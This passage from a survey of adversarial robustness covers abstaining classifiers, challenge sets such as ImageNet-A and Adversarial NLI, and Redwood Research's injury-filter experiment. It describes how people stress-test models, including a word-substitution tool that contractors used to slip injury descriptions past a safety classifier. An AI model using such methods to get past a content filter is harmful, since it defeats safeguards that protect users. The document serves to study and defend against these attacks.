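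### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

Goldwasser and colleagues require few mistakes rather than none. Their attacker knows the classifier and the learning method, has unlimited computing power, and may submit any inputs. They still assume that the true rule belongs to a known collection and stays the same. They also let the model see a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before it has to answer any of them.

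The size of the collection is now measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules in the collection can assign labels in every possible combination. For cut-offs on a line, d is 1, because a single number can be labelled "low" or "high", but the smaller of two numbers can't be labelled "high" while the larger is labelled "low". For straight lines in a plane, d is 3.

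Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. Since the true rule is in the collection, h can fit them all.
2. Receive n test inputs from the attacker.
3. Look for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, ignoring those on which the model already abstains.
4. If there is one, abstain wherever that rule and h differ, and return to step 3. If there is none, let h answer the rest.

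When the search ends, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the test inputs. If it were wrong on more, the true rule would meet the conditions in step 3, and the search would continue. The model also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. Each rule the search finds agrees with h on all n training examples, so the region where they differ contains none of these examples and is probably small. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so the search takes fewer than 1/ε rounds.

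With probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers and the share of ordinary inputs on which the model abstains are both at most

ε\* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, a million training examples and a million test inputs, this is about 2%. No previous result gave such a guarantee against arbitrary test inputs, even for very simple collections. But 2% of a million is about 20,000 wrong answers, and each could be a confident mistake.

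Setting ε lower reduces the errors but makes the model abstain more. In general, the share of ordinary inputs on which it abstains is at most

(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

The theorem guarantees no errors in the batch only if ε is below 1/n. The limit on the abstention rate is then more than 2d · log₂(2n), which exceeds 1, so the model may abstain on everything. The theorem therefore can't guarantee both that the model makes no confident mistakes and that it answers any of the inputs.

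A better algorithm couldn't improve much on ε\*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some collections, the combined rate of errors and false abstentions must be at least a constant times √(d/n). Halving this minimum takes about four times as many examples. The minimum depends on the number of test inputs in the same way, so a small batch can't provide a strong guarantee. If even the best rule gets a share η of ordinary and test inputs wrong, no method can guarantee a combined rate below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η = 1%.

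A batch of test inputs helps because one odd letter "a" may look normal, but thousands of nearly identical ones stand out. In the letter experiment, a simplified version of the method trained a second classifier to tell training letters from test letters, and abstained on letters that clearly came from the test set. At a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and false abstentions low. A content filter that reviews a day's uploads could work this way, but a self-driving car has to react to each picture as it arrives. The method is also less useful against an attacker who needs only one mistake and so has no reason to repeat it.

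### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, dispense with the batch. In each of T rounds, the attacker either lets nature draw an input at random or inserts one of its own, and the model doesn't know which. The model answers or abstains, and then learns the true label. Its total error is

(wrong answers in all rounds) + (abstentions on natural inputs).

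Abstaining on an inserted input costs nothing, so the attacker can't raise the total just by inserting more inputs.

An attacker can defeat a model that can't abstain, even on the task with the cut-off, by repeatedly submitting the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the model is wrong half of the time, however long the game lasts. A model that may abstain can decline to answer these midpoints without penalty.

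If the model knows the distribution of natural inputs, Goel and colleagues limit the total error to O(d² log T). Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve this to

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3) and expected false abstentions ≤ 2T/β,

where the designer can choose any positive β. For each input, their model compares the rules that would remain if the label were "bird" with those that would remain if it were "bicycle". It measures the size of each group by how many random natural inputs the rules in it could still label in every combination. If both groups are large, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the label that goes with the larger group. A mistake then leaves only the smaller group, so the model's uncertainty shrinks by a constant factor, and this can happen only a limited number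 of times. On a natural input, both groups are rarely large.

Over a million rounds with d = 10 and β = T, the model makes at most 480 mistakes, and the expected number of false abstentions is at most two. These numbers are small given that hundreds of thousands of the inputs may be adversarial, but a contest would end at the first mistake.

The guarantees are weaker when the distribution is unknown. For this case, Goel and colleagues proved limits of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, only for collections with d = 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. The 2025 thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* corrects parts of their argument for unknown distributions. It also begins to address noisy labels, for cut-offs on an interval with a known distribution.

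Blanchard and colleagues answer the question for any collection with a finite d, if the attacker fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, their model makes O(T^α) mistakes and O(d · T^(1−α)) false abstentions. With d = 1, α = ½ and a million rounds, both limits are around 1,000, ignoring constant factors. An earlier algorithm by Yu and Blanchard had limits that grew as T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds. With α = 0, the number of mistakes no longer grows with T, but the model may abstain on a fixed share of natural inputs, possibly all of them.

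They also prove that this trade-off is the best possible in general. For each α, there is a collection for which every model exceeds one of the two limits, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, then, a model that starts out knowing neither the rule nor the distribution must lose a lot of coverage to make almost no mistakes.

The results are weaker for an attacker who adapts to the model's answers, as one in a contest would. For linear classifiers with p input values, the limit on mistakes over T rounds includes a term of order p⁵ · log⁵ T. With ten input values and a million rounds, this term is far more than a million, so the limit gives no guarantee. The term is even larger for images, which have thousands of input values.

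All these models also depend on corrections. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon detects whether the prediction was right. Some of their guarantees still hold if the model receives the true label only when it answers, but a model that labels photographs usually doesn't receive it even then.

### Is abstaining easier than answering correctly?

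In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) shows that detecting an attacked image and labelling it correctly are closely related tasks when the changes are small, although many developers have hoped that detection would be easier. He calls a model that may abstain a "detector". A detector is robust at distance ε on a photograph x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or abstains.

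One can use any such detector to build a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it abstains, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and return that label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

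Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance of x, so the label is correct.

The same reasoning underlies error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many by choosing the closest valid message.

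Anyone with a detector could write the code for this classifier, but running it exactly would take far too long because of the search. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are about 10^2,931 images to check. A search that follows gradients is faster but can miss the relevant image.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, again with an impractical search. The detector abstains whenever some image within ε/2 of its input would get a different label. With unlimited computing time, abstaining therefore doubles the distance a model can withstand. However, coverage may fall, because the detector may also abstain on any ordinary photograph for which the classifier isn't robust. If the leading CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 were exact, that classifier would yield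 a detector that is robust at 16/255 on 73.71% of photographs.

Tramèr used the reduction to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the developers reported an error rate of 5% on ordinary photographs, a missed-attack rate of up to 19% and a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. Even if these failures never overlap, the detector would be robust on at least 56% of photographs at a Euclidean distance of 4. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any known at the time. Some of the margins were small (7% against 5% in one case), but others were very large. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

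Certified results fit the pattern much better. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the accuracies were 33% and 32%, respectively.

The reduction is a good reason to distrust a surprising claim about a detector, but it doesn't disprove the claim. The classifier it implies is too slow to run, so it arguably wouldn't be a breakthrough, and the detector may be genuine. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but he argues that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to hold robust classifiers back. Adversarially trained networks can already withstand every attack tried on their CIFAR-10 training images but fail on new ones, and the reduction requires no extra training data.

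The argument works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover pictures made from scratch or stickers measured by their area. It still matters for the bird-or-bicycle contest, where Brown and colleagues required models to label at least 80% of clean pictures correctly. A model that did this and never made a confident mistake would be a robust detector on those pictures, at any distance small enough to leave them unambiguous. Its existence would imply that some classifier can withstand changes half as large on at least 80% of clean pictures. With only two very different classes, that may be achievable for small changes, since the winner of the warm-up withstood all the fixed attacks.

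## Test sets collected by searching for errors

A challenge set is a fixed test set that researchers collect by looking for inputs that models get wrong and people get right. Like the bird-or-bicycle contest, it uses human labels and a search for errors, but it has no live attacker, because the search ends before most of the models tested on it exist. Because the set is fixed, anyone can run a new model on it and compare the score with earlier ones. Unlike the guarantees for abstaining models, a challenge set requires no assumptions about the correct labelling rule.

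### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that image classifiers mislabel. They built this set, ImageNet-A, in five steps.

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding pairs that are easy to confuse. A network that mistakes a Persian cat for a candle has made a worse error than one that confuses two similar terriers.
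2. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites, relying on the tags that users had given them.
3. They ran two versions of a common network, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
4. They kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled as a lynx.
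5. Graduate students, who had memorised the classes, picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students picked 80. They could have picked hundreds more with more time.

This filtering is the test set attack, carried out for 200 classes, and it also explains why scores on ImageNet-A are so low. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so a network can score close to zero on the set and still recognise most dragonflies.

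| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million photographs | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, most classifiers score 90% or more. The filtering used none of the networks in the table, so the errors are not specific to the two networks it did use. Adversarial training against small perturbations didn't help, and neither did training on the errors themselves. After the team trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still classified less than 2% of the remaining images correctly.

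These networks date from 2012 to 2020, so their scores show how hard the set was when it was new. Image models have improved a great deal since.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students labelled about 90% of the images correctly, so about 750 images would be too hard even for a trained person. DeiT-base got nearly 5,400 wrong, so at least 4,600 of its errors were on images that a person would have labelled correctly. A unanimous panel would reject some of these images but is very unlikely to reject them all.

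It is less clear how many of the errors would remain if the networks could abstain. The filter required a low probability for the correct class but not a high one for the wrong class, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of them. The team also released ImageNet-O, 2,000 pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence even though they show things outside its list of classes. These pictures have no correct label, so they don't count as confident mistakes.

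### The errors that remain on ImageNet

Researchers can examine every error that a strong model still makes on an ordinary test set, instead of searching for new photographs. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for ViT-3B, a network with three billion adjustable weights. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one valid label, so the researchers used a set of 20,000 for which experts had already recorded every label they considered correct. ViT-3B was right on 96.3% of these pictures and made 676 apparent mistakes.

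Five of the researchers reviewed the mistakes, using a labelling guide, other pictures of the same class and web searches. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though the car had no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same model of car with the same style of number plate, so the network was right. A judge with only 30 seconds would probably have recorded an error.

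The reviewers found that 298 of the 676 answers were correct, were unclear, or had been compared with a faulty official label. They sorted the other 378 by severity.

- A major mistake is one that a person who understands the classes would find obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.
- A minor mistake is subtler, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, two large white breeds of dog.

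The reviewers counted 155 major mistakes. These come closest to confident mistakes, although the reviewers decided by discussion and majority, not unanimity. The original error count was therefore more than four times too high as an estimate of confident mistakes. Still, ViT-3B made these errors, which hardly anyone would make, even though it was by then slightly more accurate than the best human labeller on a sample of 1,000 pictures (97.8% against 97.4%).

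A better network made fewer errors but different ones. Greedy Soups, which combines several trained networks into one, had 249 errors after the same review, and the reviewers rated 35.7% of them as major. It corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but gave apparently wrong answers on 170 pictures that ViT-3B had got right. The published counts imply that at least 78 of those answers were really errors. Testing Greedy Soups only on ViT-3B's known errors would have missed all of these new errors.

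Vasudevan and colleagues nevertheless published a short list of known errors, ImageNet-M, which contains the 68 pictures on which at least three out of four strong models made a major mistake. They had checked the labels so thoroughly that they thought a future model could get all 68 right. A version of CoCa, one of the newest models in 2022, got 42 right.

### Writers, models and verifiers

For text, researchers can pay people to write the inputs. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in rounds to collect examples for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a short passage and a statement, then decides whether the statement is definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither.

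1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that fits the label but might fool the model.
2. The model answers, and the writer sees the probability it gives each label. If the answer is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the answer is wrong, two other people label the example. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie. The researchers discard the example if the verifiers' verdict still differs from the writer's.
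4. At the end of the round, the researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as a test set, train a stronger model on the rest of the data, and start again with the new model as the target.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The writer and both verifiers considered this definitely correct, but the model answered "neither".

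| Round | Model attacked | Examples | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | about 19,000 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | about 47,000 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several newer copies | about 103,000 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

BERT and RoBERTa were leading language models of 2018 and 2019. The third round is hard to compare with the second because it included news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, which all three rounds used, the rate of confirmed errors fell from 18.33% in the first round to 8.07% in the second and 6.92% in the third. The models improved with each round, but untrained writers could still fool them.

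In the second and third rounds, the verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so the error rate would have looked about twice as high without them. The judges of Adversarial GLUE also rejected many of the altered sentences, though automatic attacks had produced those sentences.

Confirmation is still a weaker standard than unanimous certainty, because one verifier out of three may disagree. A language expert later reviewed 500 test-quality examples per round and found that 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. The rest are probably clear enough for most readers, but nobody asked the verifiers whether they were certain.

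### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this loop into a public website that opened with four tasks. They argued that the worst case matters much more than the average case for systems that people rely on, so a test should let people look for errors directly.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
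| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The last column is the number of errors that other people confirmed, divided by the number of examples written. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, since the models and instructions differed. The first figure also doesn't match the earlier paper, in which confirmed errors made up 9.52% of the examples from all three rounds. The fourth round had added only about 1,000 examples by the time of the later paper, too few to raise the total above roughly 10%, so the two papers probably counted differently.

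The team adapted the loop to each task. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using casual online workers. For about half of the entries in the later rounds, the analysts also wrote a second version, changed as little as possible to reverse the label. A model that has learned to react to certain words tends to get one of the two versions wrong. For the positive-or-negative task, some writers edited sentences from real reviews, which produced more varied language than writing from scratch.

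Kiela and colleagues put the cost of collecting each Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two conventional data sets, and expect this cost to rise as models become harder to fool. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) later extended the site by letting developers upload whole models, so that the organisers could score them all in the same way and visitors could try them out. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for creating new tasks.

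### Unfair rankings

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a test built from one model's errors rewards other models for being different from it, whether or not they are better. In an invented example, model A gets 20 of 1,000 clear pictures wrong and model B gets 30 wrong, including five that A also gets wrong. On a challenge set made of the 20 pictures A got wrong, A scores zero and B scores 75%, although B makes more errors overall.

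The same thing happened in Adversarial NLI. The table compares a BERT model and a RoBERTa model, both trained on the first round's examples.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, a conventional test | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Round 1, built against BERT | 44.2% | 68.7% |
| Round 2, built against RoBERTa | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| Round 3, built against newer copies of RoBERTa | 29.3% | 22.0% |

Each model does worse than the other on the sets built to fool its own type of model. BERT's lead in the second round also means very little, because random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. ImageNet-M has the same problem. ViT-3B scores zero by design, while most older and much weaker networks, some as old as AlexNet, get between 10 and 25 of the 68 pictures right.

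The search also discards everything the attacked model already does well, so a new model could lose one of those skills without its score falling. Nor does the score estimate an error rate, because the set isn't a random sample from any ordinary source of inputs. For example, ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong and a few students found clear, so DeiT-base's accuracy of 28.2% on them doesn't estimate its accuracy on any other collection of photographs.

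Bowman and Dahl would rather make ordinary test sets harder, larger and more carefully labelled. They acknowledge that this is expensive. Even on optimistic assumptions, half a million examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over a million dollars.

Kiela and colleagues reply that nobody has to rely on a single round. They recommend scoring models on every round so far as well as on good conventional tests, and using several different models as targets. In the invented example, the errors of A and B together make a set of 45 pictures. A gets 25 of them right and B gets 15, so A, the better model, again ranks first. Such a set ranks models correctly as long as it includes all of their errors.

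It doesn't work for new models. Suppose model C gets 100 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, but only ten of those are among the 45. C gets 35 of the 45 right and ranks first, although it makes more than three times as many errors as B on the full 1,000. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for models that nobody has attacked yet. They assume that good models of several kinds will together fail on most of the inputs that a future model would get wrong, but they have no guarantee of this.

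The live error rate may be the better reply. If writers attack each model separately, with equal skill and the same passages, no model is tested on inputs designed for another. Bowman and Dahl themselves think occasional contests of this type, which compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each system, could usefully accompany ordinary tests.

Unfair rankings are a serious problem for anyone choosing between A and B. They matter much less for testing the claim that a model makes no confident mistakes, because one clear picture that the model confidently gets wrong refutes that claim, however the researchers found it.

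### Platinum benchmarks

A more recent approach removes the bad questions from existing tests. In 2025, many older tests of language models seemed nearly solved. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, for example, and developers tended to blame the remaining 5% on mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They call a test "platinum" if its questions and answers are clean enough for a reliable model to score 100%, so that any remaining errors are the model's.

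The researchers took samples from fifteen well-known tests of maths, logic, reading, common sense and understanding of tables and pictures. Several language models answered each question, and the researchers examined every one that at least one model got wrong. If only the official answer was wrong, they corrected it. If the question itself was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, they removed it. For example, one GSM8K problem mentions ten stalls of cows and then divides more cows among "the twenty stalls". Another question asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks when there is no way to tell.

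| Sample | Original questions | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six maths tests | 1,312 | 76 | 1,236 |
| Three logic tests | 600 | 9 | 591 |
| One test about tables | 200 | 27 | 173 |
| Three reading tests | 750 | 193 | 557 |
| One test of common sense | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| One test about photographs | 600 | 352 | 248 |
| Total | 3,662 | 662 | 3,000 |

They also corrected 26 official answers, not counting the photograph test, for which they rewrote all the answers in a new format. In the GSM8K sample, they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected one answer, which together affected 9% of the sample. (The paper's introduction gives 5%.) For most of the fifteen tests, bad questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

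The rest were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned tests, none of the leading models of January 2025 answered every question correctly. One question describes someone who couldn't find a spoon and stirred their coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked whether the pen or the coffee got full of ink, most models chose the pen. The researchers also found systematic errors. When a question asked for the second of two events, several models gave the first one more than 85% of the time.

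These results describe models that are well over a year old, and newer ones have probably fixed many of the errors. The method is the more lasting contribution. Developers discard a conventional test once models score about 95%, which is roughly when the search for rare errors becomes interesting. Vendrow and colleagues want developers to keep using a test until some model makes no errors.

Their definition of reliability is close to the absence of confident mistakes, but the scoring compares the model's answer with the correct one, so a model that says it isn't sure gets no more credit than one that says the pen is full of ink. That is reasonable for such easy questions, because a model that abstained on them wouldn't be very useful. For harder questions, it is essential to distinguish a wrong answer from no answer.

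### SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) present SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have one indisputable answer. They collected the questions by looking for ones that GPT-4 got wrong, and they grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt the ones it is unsure about.

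Coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the three grades. Suppose a model gets 1,600 questions right and 1,000 wrong, and doesn't attempt the other 1,726. It has 60% coverage and 38% selective risk. A second model that also gets 1,600 right but only 100 wrong has 39% coverage and 6% selective risk. A test that counted only right answers would rank the two equally, but the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would put the second model far ahead. When SimpleQA was new, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude models of the time got fewer than half of the questions right.

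Most people can tell a bird from a bicycle, but they can't answer SimpleQA's questions from memory. They agree on the answers only after looking them up. SimpleQA therefore measures whether a model recognises the limits of what it has memorised.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found that some of SimpleQA's reference answers, which were meant to be indisputable, were wrong, and that its questions were unevenly distributed. It filters the set down to 1,000 questions, less than a quarter of the original number, and rewrites some of them. It also improves the instructions for the language model that grades the answers. Grading is fairly easy because the model only has to compare a short answer with a reference, but people no longer check each verdict.

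*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test with stricter rules about the source of the answers. Its questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia has to support every answer, so the model probably saw the fact in training. The answers also can't change over time, so "Who was the US president in 1995?" is acceptable because it gives the year. Like SimpleQA, the test keeps only questions that were hard for existing models, so it has the same problem of ranking new models on old models' errors.

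### What a perfect score would show

A perfect score on a test with uncorrected labels would be a bad sign. In a sample of 300 questions from SVAMP, another school-level maths test, Vendrow and colleagues found three with wrong official answers and 27 that were themselves flawed. One question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags somebody has, but the official answer is 2. A model that understood every question would answer 14 and be marked wrong. If a model matched all 300 official answers, it had most likely seen them before.

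Cleaning removes most of these errors but probably not all. Vendrow and colleagues and Vasudevan and colleagues examined only the items that at least one model had got wrong. If an official answer is wrong and every model repeats it, nobody looks at the question, and the shared mistake counts as correct. Comparing models can't reveal these confident mistakes. To find them, people would have to check a sample of the items on which all the models agree.

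A model can also score too high because test pictures have leaked into its training data. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures in its training set, all with different labels there. When they removed the duplicates from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on those pictures, measured against the single official label, rose from 26.9% to 40.2%. The network had evidently learned the conflicting labels. If the labels had matched, the duplicates would probably have raised the score instead. The duplicates had a negligible effect on the overall score because they made up only 1.6% of the test, but a public challenge set of 68 pictures could leak into training data in full.

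Exact copies are also the easiest to find. The team came across many near-duplicates, such as other photographs from the same session. For text, a web page that discusses a test question can reveal the answer without repeating the question word for word. Keeping the test private would help, but outsiders then couldn't check its labels.

Even with clean labels and no leakage, the strength of the result depends on how the researchers chose the questions. The zero-failure bound of about 3/n applies only to random samples. If a model answered all 3,000 platinum questions correctly, its error rate on similar questions from the same fifteen sources, in the same proportions and after the same cleaning, would be at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. For a perfect score on a single test of 200 questions, the bound would be 1.5%. ImageNet-M gives no such bound, because its 68 pictures aren't a random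 sample of any larger set.

Language models that choose their words partly at random, as those in the platinum study did, can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. A model that gets each of 200 questions right 99.9% of the time has an 82% chance of a perfect score on one run, but anyone who asks the same questions enough times will see it fail.

An attacker can try new inputs as well as repeat those in a test set. Hendrycks and colleagues describe pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers label as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. A model might recognise the one frame in a test set and fail on the next. In Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 71.2% on the first round and 44.3% on the second after it trained on examples from both. Writers then attacked the improved model with new passages, and 8.60% of their examples were confirmed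 errors, slightly more than in the previous round.

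## How much effort it takes to break a model

A challenge set records the errors a search found, but the time the search took is also evidence. If skilled attackers need a month to find a confident mistake in model A and an hour to find one in model B, then A is harder to break, although this doesn't prove that either model is robust. The writers who attacked models for Adversarial NLI needed only three to six minutes per confirmed error.

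### Keeping injuries out of stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a text filter that would block every description of an injury. They paid people to break it and timed them. Their system read three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth. A language model proposed the new sentence, and a classifier estimated the probability that it described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another, up to 100 times.

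An injury meant anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut, including illness and death. It also had to be new, or worse than the first three sentences suggested. If the classifier let through a sentence describing such an injury, the team counted it as a catastrophic failure.

A lower threshold stops more injuries but also discards more harmless sentences, which could make the stories worse. To measure this effect, the team asked people to choose between filtered and unfiltered continuations of the same story. A 50% preference for the filtered version would mean filtering did not make the stories worse. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this preference stayed above 48%. This threshold was between 0.0017 and 0.0021, depending on the classifier, so the system discarded any sentence with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2%. It rejected about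 a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people preferred the filtered version between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time.

The system can use a strict threshold with little loss because the language model can always write another sentence to replace a rejected one. A program that labels photographs has to work with the ones it is given, so a threshold this strict would probably leave a large share of them unlabeled. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict threshold and say that it may not work as well for other kinds of text.

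### The time to find a failure

The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds, adding the failures to the training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier labelled safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors edited existing passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most. This is similar to using gradients to alter the pixels of a photograph, except that a person checks that the passage still describes an injury.

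Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers, with and without the tool. The table gives the average time per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The time it takes to break a model depends on the attackers' tools as well as on the model. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time, both with the tool and without it. But a contractor with the tool still broke the improved classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes that contractors without it took to break the original.

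Training made no measurable difference to failures on ordinary inputs. The team collected 100,033 new examples without trying to fool the classifiers, and 2,447 of them described an injury. Both classifiers missed two of these. The estimated failure rate of the whole system was 3.0 per 100,000 sentences before training and 2.2 after, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. At the higher rate, somebody reading the system's output at 20 seconds a sentence would need about 185 hours to find one failure, compared with 13 minutes for the contractors, who searched deliberately.

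Many of the contractors' failures were borderline. The worst in a sample of ten against the final classifier has a woman jump to her death and then meet her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. Two people judged each example, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.39% of the ordinary ones. A contest that required unanimous certainty would reject some of these failures, so finding an unambiguous one took longer than the averages in the table.

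### The team's later verdict

The researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive. They had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and they concluded that they had fallen well short. After they published the paper, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of containing an injury.

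The team suspected that much of the measured gain was superficial. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs of the contractors' editing without getting better at recognising injuries. Contractors often repeated a few simple tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the edited passages. The team also asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which encouraged them to write passages that were barely injurious.

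The researchers thought these mistakes, along with a rather small classifier, might explain the result, so they didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work. They did conclude that robustness on a hard task will be difficult to achieve. Their doubts also apply to the doubled times, because if the classifier had learned to spot one style of attack, an attacker with another style might have needed no longer than before.

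### Ninety days without a break

Ziegler and colleagues could measure the time per failure because failures were common. If attackers find no failures, the only evidence is how long they tried. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have relied on this kind of evidence, since the first staked model to survive for 90 days was to win the main prize.

Suppose breaks arrive at random, at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance of seeing none in t days is then

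P(no break) = e^(−λt).

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for λ gives the highest rate that is still plausible, 2.996/t, or about 3/t. For 90 days, that is about one break a month. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one model in 20 would survive that long. The zero-failure bound for random samples has the same 3, but counts images instead of days.

| Average time to a break | Chance of surviving 90 days |
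|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0003% |
| 30 days | 5% |
| 90 days | 37% |
| 6 months | 61% |
| 1 year | 78% |

Surviving for 90 days therefore rules out that a model is very fragile, but not that it is moderately fragile. A model that broke once a month on average, the highest rate not ruled out, would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of lasting another year. Showing with the same confidence that a model breaks at most once a year would require a contest that ran for three years without a break.

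The calculation also assumes that the organisers picked one model in advance, but the prize goes to the first of many to survive. If they staked ten models, each with an average of 30 days to a break, there would be a 40% chance that at least one lasted 90 days by luck. They would have to require nearly 160 days to reduce that chance to 5%.

### What the calculation assumes

Even for a single model, the limit of one break a month holds only under certain conditions:

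- Attackers keep working at the same pace. If everyone gives up after a week, the contest provides seven days of evidence, which limits the rate only to about three breaks a week.
- The attackers are skilled. Ninety days of work by people who don't know how to calculate a gradient says little about what an expert could do.
- The prize is worth their time. Otherwise, the skilled attackers stay away.
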